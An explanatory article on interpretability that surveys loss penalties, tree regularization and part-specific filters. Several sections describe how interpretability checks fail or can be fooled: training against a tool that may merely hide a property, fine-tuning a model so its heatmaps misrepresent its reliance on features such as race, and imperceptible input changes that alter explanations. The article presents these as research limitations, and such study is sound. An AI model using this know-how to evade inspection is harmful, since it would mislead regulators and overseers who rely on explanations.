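# Changing a neural network's loss, filters, embeddings and weights to make it more interpretable

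## Why ordinary networks are hard to read, and which parts can be changed

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers that no programmer sets by hand. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the program performs some task well, such as sorting photographs or continuing a text. Interpretability research tries to work out what the trained numbers do. Most of it uses post hoc methods, which interpret a network after training without changing how it was built or trained. A smaller body of work uses component-level modifications, which change one part of the network or its training so that people can understand the trained result more easily. The most ambitious aim of this work is reverse engineering, which means working out from the numbers inside a trained network what computation it performs.

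In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this work is needed because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

### The parts of a network

A small classifier, for example, might sort photographs into cats, dogs and cars. Each photograph is 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 12,288 numbers. The output is three scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Several layers lie between the input and the output, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last step is called a ReLU, one of several possible activation functions, and the result is the neuron's activation. A neuron excites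 one in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

A neuron connected to every pixel would need 12,288 weights and would detect its pattern in only one place. Image networks therefore use filters, which are small sets of weights. Here, a filter covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, so it has 75 weights. The network slides the filter over the whole image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid, called the filter's activation map, shows where in the photograph the pattern occurs. Networks of this kind are called convolutional, and papers about them often call a whole filter a "neuron" or a "unit".

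Suppose the last layer before the scores has 16 neurons. This layer represents each photograph as a list of 16 numbers, called the photograph's embedding. Each embedding is a point in a 16-dimensional space, called the embedding space. Photographs that the network treats alike lie close together in this space.

Training begins with random weights. For each labeled photograph, a loss function turns the three scores into one number, the loss, which is large when the correct class scored low. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of photographs. The loss does not depend on whether a person could understand the weights.

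Even this toy classifier could have a hundred thousand weights, but their number is not the main reason networks are hard to read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with thousands of neurons, and found many weights that could be understood. For example, some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and the weights connecting them to simpler curve detectors are arranged in the shape of that curve. A car neuron in a later layer uses window detectors at the top of its receptive field and wheel detectors at the bottom. A weight makes sense once we know what the neurons at both ends respond to. It is harder to interpret when one of those neurons responds to more than one kind of thing.

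### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle property, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bodies, which had nothing in common. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can read separately.

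The same team saw how such neurons might arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has neurons, with features sharing neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "wheel". It corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons.

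In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to work through by hand. Suppose three features, whiskers, wheels and floppy ears, share two neurons. Whiskers get the direction (1, 0), wheels (-0.5, 0.87) and floppy ears (-0.5, -0.87), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. As in the simplest of their models, the two neurons can take negative values because the ReLU is applied only in the next layer. To read a feature back, that layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adds the two products, and applies the ReLU, which sets a negative result to zero.

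| In the photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Whiskers read as | Wheels read as | Floppy ears read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | -0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floppy ears | -0.5 | -0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whiskers and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron responds to all three features, so its activation alone does not identify any of them. A value of -0.5 could mean wheels or floppy ears. If only one feature appears at a time, the network still recovers it exactly, because the interference is -0.5 and the ReLU sets it to zero. If two features appear together, the network outputs each at half strength. If all three appear, its output is the same as for a photograph with none of them.

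Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If three features each appear independently in 5% of photographs, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of them, but that rises to half if each feature appears in half the photographs. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks with two neurons on five features. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave one dimension each to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle in the table.

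In another experiment, 40 neurons, each with its own ReLU, had to compute a simple function of 100 features. When the features were common, every neuron served one feature, but when each feature was present in only about one in a thousand inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In the two-neuron case, rotating all three arrows together would leave the network working as well as before, so nothing favors lining features up with individual neurons. Applying an activation function to each neuron separately does favor this alignment, but not enough to produce it when features are rare.

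The switch between the two regimes was sharp, which suggests that a network without superposition is possible. Getting one was easy in the toy models, where penalizing activation size in the loss removed superposition but increased the error. The team expected a large increase in error for real networks with a fixed number of neurons. They also wrote that it was very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

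Superposition is one cause of polysemantic neurons, but probably not the only one, so *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result in which chance patterns in the random starting weights produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Making a layer wider therefore might not eliminate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats rare features as natural candidates for sharing directions, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner ones.

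### Inspection, training and architecture

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes three ways to get an understandable network, which the post *Transparency Trichotomy* develops. Transparency via inspection means studying the trained network as it is, as post hoc methods do. Transparency via training means using the training process to push the network towards being understandable. Transparency via architecture means designing the network so that its structure is easier to follow whatever weights it ends up with.

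Four kinds of change recur in the work on component-level modification, and each has its place in this scheme.

| Part changed | What it could mean for the cat, dog and car classifier | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A penalty makes complicated behaviour costly, so that training gives up a little accuracy for simplicity | Training |
| Filters | Each filter belongs to one part of one class, so that one activation map marks cat ears and nothing else | Architecture, training or both |
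| Embedding space | Coordinates stand for named concepts ("has whiskers") or for closeness to stored pieces of training photographs | Architecture, usually with extra terms in the loss |
| Input-dependent weights | The network computes fresh weights for each photograph, so that each score is a weighted sum of that photograph's pixels | Architecture |

These categories overlap. Giving a layer one slot per concept is an architectural change, but training must also ensure that the slot for whiskers actually represents whiskers. Training a language model with nearly all of its weights held at zero, so that there are few connections to trace, also combines a training method with a design goal. Modified networks still need to be inspected, but the changes make inspection easier.

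Both routes that change the network can go wrong because training can only optimise what a formula measures, and any formula for "understandable" is a stand-in. Training may improve the measure and leave the network as obscure as before. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) gives an example. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer indicates this. The model may have stopped caring about them, or it may only have changed in a way the tool doesn't detect. Hubinger judged that there had been essentially no progress at the time on tools that stay reliable under such training.

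Relying on a network's architecture to understand it is risky because a component's label may not describe everything it computes. *Transparency Trichotomy* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a component called the value network. The name suggests that this component estimates how good a position is, but nothing in the training guarantees that it computes only that. The post also describes a more extreme case, an electronic circuit produced by evolutionary search. One of its logic gates was connected to nothing, yet the circuit failed without it because the design exploited physical side effects, which a wiring diagram would not have shown. Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable designs are worth their drawbacks.

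A comment under the post makes the harsher objection that all three routes share one problem, because nobody has a definition of "understanding a model" precise enough to optimise for. The objection is fair, and it applies to every claim that a modified network is more interpretable than an ordinary one. Researchers use proxy measures instead.

### Yardsticks

**Overlap with labelled concepts.** Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, proposed a score that needs no human judge for each neuron. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours to whole objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, scale its activation map up to the size of the image, and mark the region above that level. They compare the region M with the region L that carries a concept's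 label, summing over all the relevant images:

IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

A filter counts as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) between the pixels it marks and the pixels labeled with that concept is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The threshold is low enough that a filter counts as a detector if it marks 100 pixels and shares only 8 of them with a 100-pixel label, which gives a ratio of 8/192, or about 0.042.

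In their most important experiment, they used a random rotation to mix the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, into 256 new units. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the rotated network classifies as well as the original, but the number of distinct detectors fell by 80%. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ greatly in how readable their units are. If they couldn't, there would be little point in modifying networks for readability.

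Dissection misses a good deal. A neuron that tracks something absent from the labels scores badly, however clear it is. The method keeps only the best-matching label, so it may count a neuron for cats and cars as only a cat detector. It also looks only at the strongest responses, while Elhage and colleagues noticed that their toy neurons often had one main feature at high activation and a mixture of others at lower activation. Results also depend on the scoring formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only for pets. Recall, the share of the neuron's firing that a label covers, is perfect for both "animal" and "pet", whereas IoU is perfect only for "pet".

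**Faithfulness under ablation.** An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching a part off and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Of the 512 units in the layer, the four that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four switched off, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 switched off, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

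Average accuracy can therefore hide a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy but greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. Ablation also has limits. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) note that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others are disturbed with it, and that some neurons are redundant. Removing a redundant neuron can make it look unused because other neurons make up for its loss. When accuracy does drop, the drop shows that a part matters but not what it does.

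One way to measure interpretability is to show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the network will do with a new input. Räuker and colleagues regard testable predictions as the only real basis for judging an interpretation, though a successful test supports the interpretation only for the kind of data used in it. This measure is the closest to what one wants from understanding, but people can often predict correctly without the explanation. Anyone who knows what a cat looks like can predict "cat" for most cat photographs. The test is therefore most informative when it uses inputs the network gets wrong and compares the results with those of people who saw no explanation.

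**Circuit size.** A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. A person has a better chance of understanding a circuit that tells cats from dogs with 20 neurons and 50 connections than one that needs 2,000 neurons. The count depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. In the scene classifier, the 20 most important units of the layer kept ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%, a loss of 3.7 points, so 20 units are enough only if that loss is acceptable. A smaller circuit is also not always easier to read, since ten polysemantic neurons can be harder to understand than a hundred that each have one clear meaning. Räuker and colleagues cite work that removed many of a network's weights, dissected what remained, and found the individual neurons no more interpretable than before.

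### Explaining one decision and reverse engineering the mechanism

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, and a coloured overlay shows that the pixels around the whiskers raised the score most. The overlay explains that one decision, but not how the network recognises whiskers, whether it would mistake a wire brush for them, or how it classifies a cat seen from behind. Bau and colleagues describe this as the difference between where a network looks and what it is looking for.

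Reverse engineering takes more work. To understand curve detectors, a single family of neurons in one early layer, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neurons, collected photographs that do the same, tested artificial curves, and rotated the curves to see the response pass from one detector to the next. They then read the detection algorithm from the incoming weights and checked that later neurons use the detectors' output as expected. Finally, they set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it closely mimicked the original.

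Many component-level modifications explain only individual decisions. A network that classifies by comparison can show which stored examples a photograph resembles, but the layers that compute the resemblance may still be opaque. A network with input-dependent weights can show exactly what each pixel added to the score, but not how the network computed those weights. Such explanations can be faithful and useful, for instance to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. They help less with what Hubinger calls worst-case transparency, the ability to say whether some property exists anywhere in a model. The cat classifier could produce a correct overlay for every photograph in its test set and still contain a neuron that reacts to a watermark absent from all of them.

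## Penalties added to the loss, 2017 to 2020

The loss is the easiest part of a network to change, because the layers can stay as they are. Researchers add a second term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss measures the network's errors. The penalty, also called a regulariser, measures something people want to reduce, such as reliance on a watermark. The coefficient λ (lambda) weights the penalty, so cutting the penalty by one unit offsets an increase of λ units in the task loss. At λ = 0 the network trains as usual, and at a very large λ the task loss has little influence.

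A penalty need not reduce accuracy, since different networks can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose a cat detector uses two features, whiskers and a photographer's watermark, each with the value 1 if present and -1 if absent. The two always agree in training, because one photographer took all the cat pictures and none of the others. The score is w₁ × whiskers + w₂ × watermark, and the task is to output 2 for cats and -2 for everything else. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) both do this perfectly. If the loss also contains λ × w₂², the penalty is λ for (1, 1) and 0 for (2, 0), so training selects (2, 0) for any positive λ. A cat photographed by somebody else has the input (1, -1), which scores 0 with weights (1, 1) and the correct 2 with weights (2, 0).

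Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights would not have helped. The sum of squared weights is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so penalizing it favors the detector that uses the watermark. The sum of absolute values is 2 for both, so penalizing it favors neither. The penalty has to target the watermark specifically, so someone has to know that the detector should not rely on it.

The size of λ matters when the penalised feature carries information that the other feature doesn't. If the two features vary independently, each is present half the time, and the correct score is their sum, the best value of w₂ is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. With λ = 9, the weight is 0.1 and the error is 0.81.

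### Input gradients

In the cat detector, w₂ is the rate at which the score changes with the watermark. A deep network has no single weight of this kind, but it does have an input gradient, which gives the rate of change of the output for a slight change in each input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised this gradient wherever a person had marked an input as irrelevant. Their loss is

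L = Σₙ Σₖ -yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the task loss, where ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. In the middle term, Aₙ_d is 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and 0 if it may. The last term is the usual penalty on the weights θ. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because a confident network can have small gradients everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant inputs should be.

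They tested the penalty on data with planted decoys. Decoy MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits, each with a 4 by 4 grey square in a random corner. The square's shade is 255 - 25 × the digit in the training images, so every 3 has a shade of 180, but it is random in the test images. A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits was 99.6% accurate on the decoy training images and 55% accurate on the decoy test images. Training with the squares marked irrelevant returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits. Another dataset combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that either could predict the label. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

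A third experiment most resembles the cat detector. The network had to sort tiny colour images into two classes, and it could do so equally well by checking whether the four corners had the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Without a penalty, it learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, though at intermediate settings it used a mixture of both. The switch required about a thousand annotated images, 5% of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

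Researchers usually set a coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. That can fail here because the held-out images may contain the same decoy, and then the network that relies on the decoy scores best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the task loss and the gradient term are about equal in size. They used 1,000 in most experiments and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When λ₁ was much too large, the network did no better than guessing.

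They also tried to do without annotations. After training one network, they marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another, and repeated the process. This was meant to produce networks that work for different reasons, from which an expert would still have to recognise the right one. On the decoy digits, a single repetition recovered the normal accuracy, but by the last repetition the network had begun to use the grey squares again in some cases.

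### Path length in a decision tree

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted networks that a person could simulate, meaning that the person could work through the steps from input to prediction in a reasonable time. This takes more than knowing that a network ignores the watermark. A person can simulate a small decision tree, which is made of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate exceeds some value. Each answer leads to another question or to a prediction.

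Tree regularization measures how long a decision tree must be to imitate the network. The researchers run the network on training examples, fit a tree to its predictions, and average the number of questions each example passes through. If 80 of 100 patients need two questions and the other 20 need seven, the average path length is three. They preferred this to the total number of questions in the tree because the total would heavily penalize a tree that is short for most patients and long for a few unusual ones.

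Training cannot use the path length directly, because gradient descent relies on how a slight change in each weight would change the penalty. Most slight changes alter no prediction, so the tree and its path length stay the same, giving gradient descent no useful slope. Occasionally a change flips a prediction, and the fitting procedure may then return a different tree, so the path length can jump. Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use its gradient.

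The second network learns from pairs of weight settings and true path lengths, about 50 pairs for toy problems and 100 for real ones. The pairs come from recent stages of the main training run, plus some random weight settings because there are few examples early on. The method discards older pairs as the main network's weights move away from them. Wu and colleagues made this work for networks with hundreds of units. Because the second network takes every weight of the main network as an input, the same design seems unlikely to work for a model with billions of weights.

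Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On an artificial task, tree regularization reached an AUC near 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while ordinary weight penalties needed an average path length above 25 to match that. On hospital records of 11,786 patients with sepsis, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than theirs at path lengths between 2 and 10. Training took less than twice as long as with an ordinary penalty.

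A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees. The tree for predicting mechanical ventilation used oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate, which he thought sensible. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital gave high risk to some young patients without organ failure and low risk to some young patients with it. This is useful to find before anyone relies on a model, but the network itself might not make the same predictions. The tree and the network agreed on 81% of test cases for deaths in hospital, the lowest agreement of any task. The highest was 93%.

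The results also describe two different models, since AUC is measured on the network and path length on the tree. A person who follows the tree usually gets the network's answer, but not through the network's own calculation. A single tree can also be a poor fit for a complicated network, so *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) uses a separate tree for each of several regions that people define in advance. These methods are hard to apply to photographs, because decisions based on the brightness of single pixels would mean little to anyone.

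### Explanation scores and prior knowledge

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) generalizes the gradient penalty to any method that assigns importance scores to parts of an input, as long as the scores are differentiable. A person specifies the scores the parts should have, and the penalty is the distance between those and the method's scores.

One penalty from this period uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and the contribution of the rest. The group can be a patch of pixels, so the penalty can treat a shape differently from the single pixels that make it up. An input gradient can't do this because it has only one number per pixel. Gradient penalties also require the derivative of a derivative, which takes extra memory. Contextual decomposition avoids that, though the saving comes mainly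 when the early layers are frozen. When a whole network was trained on the decoy digits, each pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with this penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with no penalty.

Their main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions in the dataset have a colourful patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means no cancer. The team found the patches with a program that looked for colours unlike skin, and gave them a target importance of zero. They also trained networks on decoy digits and on digits whose colours revealed the class in training but were inverted in the test.

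| Test | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Contextual decomposition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits, accuracy | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Coloured digits, accuracy (10% by guessing) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Skin lesions without patches, AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The gradient penalty works when the misleading feature sits alone in a corner of the image, but fails on the coloured digits, where the same pixels carry both colour and shape. Because a single pixel can reveal only colour, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels and left groups of pixels free to contribute. This improved accuracy to 31%, still far below the 96% that a small network reaches on ordinary digits. On the skin images, the gradient penalty might have done better with more tuning, but memory limits kept the team from trying many settings. Simply leaving the images with patches out of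 the training data gave an AUC of 0.88, only slightly worse than Rieger and colleagues' penalty.

The team tried coefficients from 0.1 to 10,000. On the coloured digits, accuracy rose as the coefficient for contextual decomposition increased, which they take as evidence that the penalty captured the reliance on colour. Higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, however. With Expected Gradients, another gradient-based penalty, accuracy also rose from near zero to 10%, but only once the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image.

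The target score need not be zero. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on data about whether defendants reoffend, and made it give race more importance so that it could learn how other features, such as age, relate to race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the network would have recommended for incarceration fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, and accuracy rose slightly. When the network could not see race, the shares were 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. This kind of penalty depends on good judgement about which features should matter, and Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

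Even a well-chosen penalty can target only features that people have noticed. In a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the skin photographs with cancer and 5% of those without, probably because doctors measure lesions that worry them. The network had learned to use the rulers, and it still used them after the team trained it to ignore the patches.

### Explanations that do not match the mechanism

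For the linear cat detector, a penalty on the gradient is a penalty on the mechanism, because the gradient is the weight. A network with even two ReLU neurons can separate them. Consider the score

whiskers + watermark + c

where c is the difference whiskers - watermark, cut off at -0.1 and 0.1. Two ReLU neurons can compute c. The difference is zero on every training photograph, and close to zero the score simplifies to 2 × whiskers. The gradient is therefore (2, 0) on all the training data, just as for the good detector, and the penalty is zero. On the cat without a watermark, though, the score is 0.1 instead of 2. The network relies on the watermark nearly as much as before, and its explanation is the one people asked for.

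*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves a general version of this. It treats the data as lying on a surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs, much as the training photographs above lie on the line where the two features agree. A function can keep its values everywhere on the surface while its derivatives at right angles to the surface take any values, so measuring accuracy on ordinary data won't reveal that the explanation has changed.

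Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three large image classifiers with a task loss plus a coefficient times a penalty on the explanation. They designed the penalty to make standard heatmaps highlight the edges of the picture or miss the pixels that had mattered most. Classification accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. One variant reduced the heatmap values of the most important pixels, as measured by Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients in a late layer. By their criterion, this fooled Grad-CAM on at least 96% of the images for all three networks.

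One manipulated network seems to have still relied on the same pixels as before, even though its heatmap had changed. When Heo and colleagues disturbed pixels in order of importance, those from the original heatmap mattered about as much to this network as to the original one, while those from the new heatmap mattered less than random ones. The team warns that a developer who finds that an income predictor relies on race could hide this from a regulator by training the model further. A developer with good intentions could do the same by accident, as in Hubinger's example of the gold coins.

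Explanations can also change when the network stays fixed. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the heatmap for a dog look like the heatmap for a cat by altering photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see. This worked for six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by around a thousandth.

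Dombrowski and colleagues traced the effect to curvature. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. ReLU neurons add sharp kinks, so they computed the explanations with a smoother activation function instead. This largely restored the original heatmaps and made new manipulations harder, though still possible. Heo and colleagues found something similar for explanations that average gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Fooling these convincingly lowered accuracy by about 10 points on a looser measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the top five.

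Even when used in good faith, a penalty on explanations leaves most of the network unexamined. Ross and colleagues measured input gradients and test accuracy, but a network could do well on both while its inner neurons remained polysemantic. Other researchers have penalized internal properties, such as the activation maps of filters or the class selectivity of neurons, or have forced most weights to zero.

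### Tests in 2025

Recent work uses explanation penalties mainly to stop networks from learning shortcuts, and treats the original gradient penalty as a method to improve on. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the weakness in the example with c. They argue that the original penalty only works well together with a strong penalty on all the weights, which smooths the network but also makes it harder to learn from the features that should count. Their version replaces the gradient at the training example with the largest gradient nearby:

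penalty = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m marks the irrelevant inputs, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ξ is a change of size less than ε that affects only those inputs. In the cat example, the score starts to depend on the watermark value when that value moves by more than 0.1, so the hidden reliance now raises the loss if ε is larger than 0.1. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient-based search, or by computing an upper limit.

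They report 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points on three real-world benchmarks. Annotating a fifth of the training examples was enough. The largest models they used were ResNet-18, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model, both already several years old. The method also protects only the neighbourhood that ε covers. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) likewise compares a gradient penalty with a newer training method on three datasets with misleading features, and reports that the newer method did best on all three at every dataset size.

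The need for someone to identify the shortcut has proved harder to remove. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties on the weights of a final linear layer that mixes legitimate features with shortcuts, without labels to tell them apart. If a legitimate feature and a shortcut agree perfectly, a penalty on absolute weights may keep either one, so the cat detector could end up with weights (0, 2) as easily as (2, 0). A penalty on squared weights shrinks the shortcut's weight but can also shrink the legitimate feature's. Gradient penalties face the same difficulty, because nothing in the training data distinguishes whiskers from the watermark.

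*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) identifies the misleading attribute with pairs of inputs that differ only in that attribute, such as the same cat with and without a watermark. Training penalises differences between the two inputs in how the network's learned features contribute to the classification. A pair may be easier to provide than a mask over pixels, especially for an attribute like colour that has no fixed location, but whoever makes the pairs must already suspect that the attribute is misleading.

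## Filters tied to one object part or class, 2018 to 2021

Penalizing input gradients can stop a network from using a watermark, but it does not restrict each filter to one kind of feature. A filter may respond to a cat's head in one photograph and a cat's leg in the next. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2018) therefore penalizes the filters' activation maps, so that each filter in the last convolutional layers learns to respond to one part of one kind of object. The method uses the same photographs and class labels as ordinary training, without part labels, and assigns parts to filters during training.

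### Matching activation maps to templates

If a filter detects a cat's left ear, its activation map should have one peak at the ear and nothing anywhere else. On a photograph of a car, the whole map should be blank. Zhang and colleagues write these expectations down as templates. An n by n map has n² templates with a peak, one for each position, and one more template for "part absent". Each entry of a template with a peak is

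t = τ × max(1 - β × d/n, -1)

where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the peak, β sets how fast the template falls away, and τ sets its scale. They chose β = 4 and τ = 0.5/n². Every entry of the "absent" template is -τ.

Suppose the ear filter produces a 3 by 3 map with a response of 9 to the ear at the top middle, two weaker responses beside it, and a response of 6 to a paw in the bottom left corner. The matching template peaks at the top middle because the response is strongest there.

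| Filter's map | Template, in multiples of τ | Map after masking, in multiples of τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 3 | -1/3, 1, -1/3 | 0, 9, 0 |
| 0, 3, 0 | -1, -1/3, -1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 6, 0, 0 | -1, -1, -1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For the template with its peak at the top middle, the fit is 9 - 1 - 1 - 6 = 1, in multiples of τ. The template with its peak at the paw gives 6 - 9 - 3 - 3 = -9, and the "absent" template gives -21. The map fits the top-middle template best, but the paw lowers that fit from 7 to 1.

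The next step turns fits into probabilities. For a map x and a template T,

p(x|T) = exp(fit of x to T) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over the filter's maps for all the training photographs. The filter loss is then the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

filter loss = -Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log [p(x|T) / p(x)]

Mutual information measures how much seeing the map reduces uncertainty about the template. The prior p(T) is a fixed guess at how often each template applies. Zhang and colleagues chose settings that make all the templates, including "absent", equally likely, so each has a prior of 1/10 for a 3 by 3 map. A filter that gives the same map for every photograph, such as one that never activates, has a loss of 0, the highest possible. The lowest possible loss is -log 10, or about -2.3, which requires every map to fit one template and no other.

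Zhang and colleagues show that the loss splits into a constant and two entropies. The first measures the uncertainty, given the map, about whether the part is present at all. They call it inter-category entropy because a part is supposed to belong to only one category. It is low when every map clearly has a peak or is clearly blank. The second measures the uncertainty about where the part is. It is low when the map has a single peak, and high when the filter responds equally to an ear and a paw.

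The formula doesn't specify cats or any other category, so during training the method assigns each filter to the category whose photographs activate it most on average. For a photograph from that category, the target is the template with its peak at the filter's strongest response. For any other photograph, it is the "absent" template. To save computation, training uses only the target template to calculate how the map should change. In the example, if the photograph shows a cat, training pushes the 9 up, each 3 down, and the 6 down three times as hard as each 3. If it shows a dog, training pushes every position down equally. These directions depend on the map already fitting its target better than it fits the templates on average, which Zhang and colleagues expect after the early stages of training.

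The templates also serve as masks. For each photograph, the network multiplies the filter's map by the template centered on the strongest response and sets negative results to zero. The last column of the table shows what remains. On a 3 by 3 map, the mask keeps only the peak, but on a 14 by 14 map it keeps everything within three steps of the peak, which is 25 of 196 positions. The network never uses the "absent" template as a mask because the category isn't available during testing. So even on a photograph of a car, the cat-ear filter passes on a small region around its strongest response, if it has one.

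### Part filters compared with ordinary filters

Zhang and colleagues modified four image classifiers, AlexNet and three versions of VGG. In each, they added a new convolutional layer on top of the last one and applied the filter loss and the mask to both. Most of the other layers started from a network already trained on 1.2 million photographs. The weight on the filter loss fell as training went on.

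The researchers tested the networks on photographs of animals because animals bend and turn, which makes their parts hard to locate. Some networks distinguished one kind of animal from everything else, and others sorted photographs into several kinds of animal.

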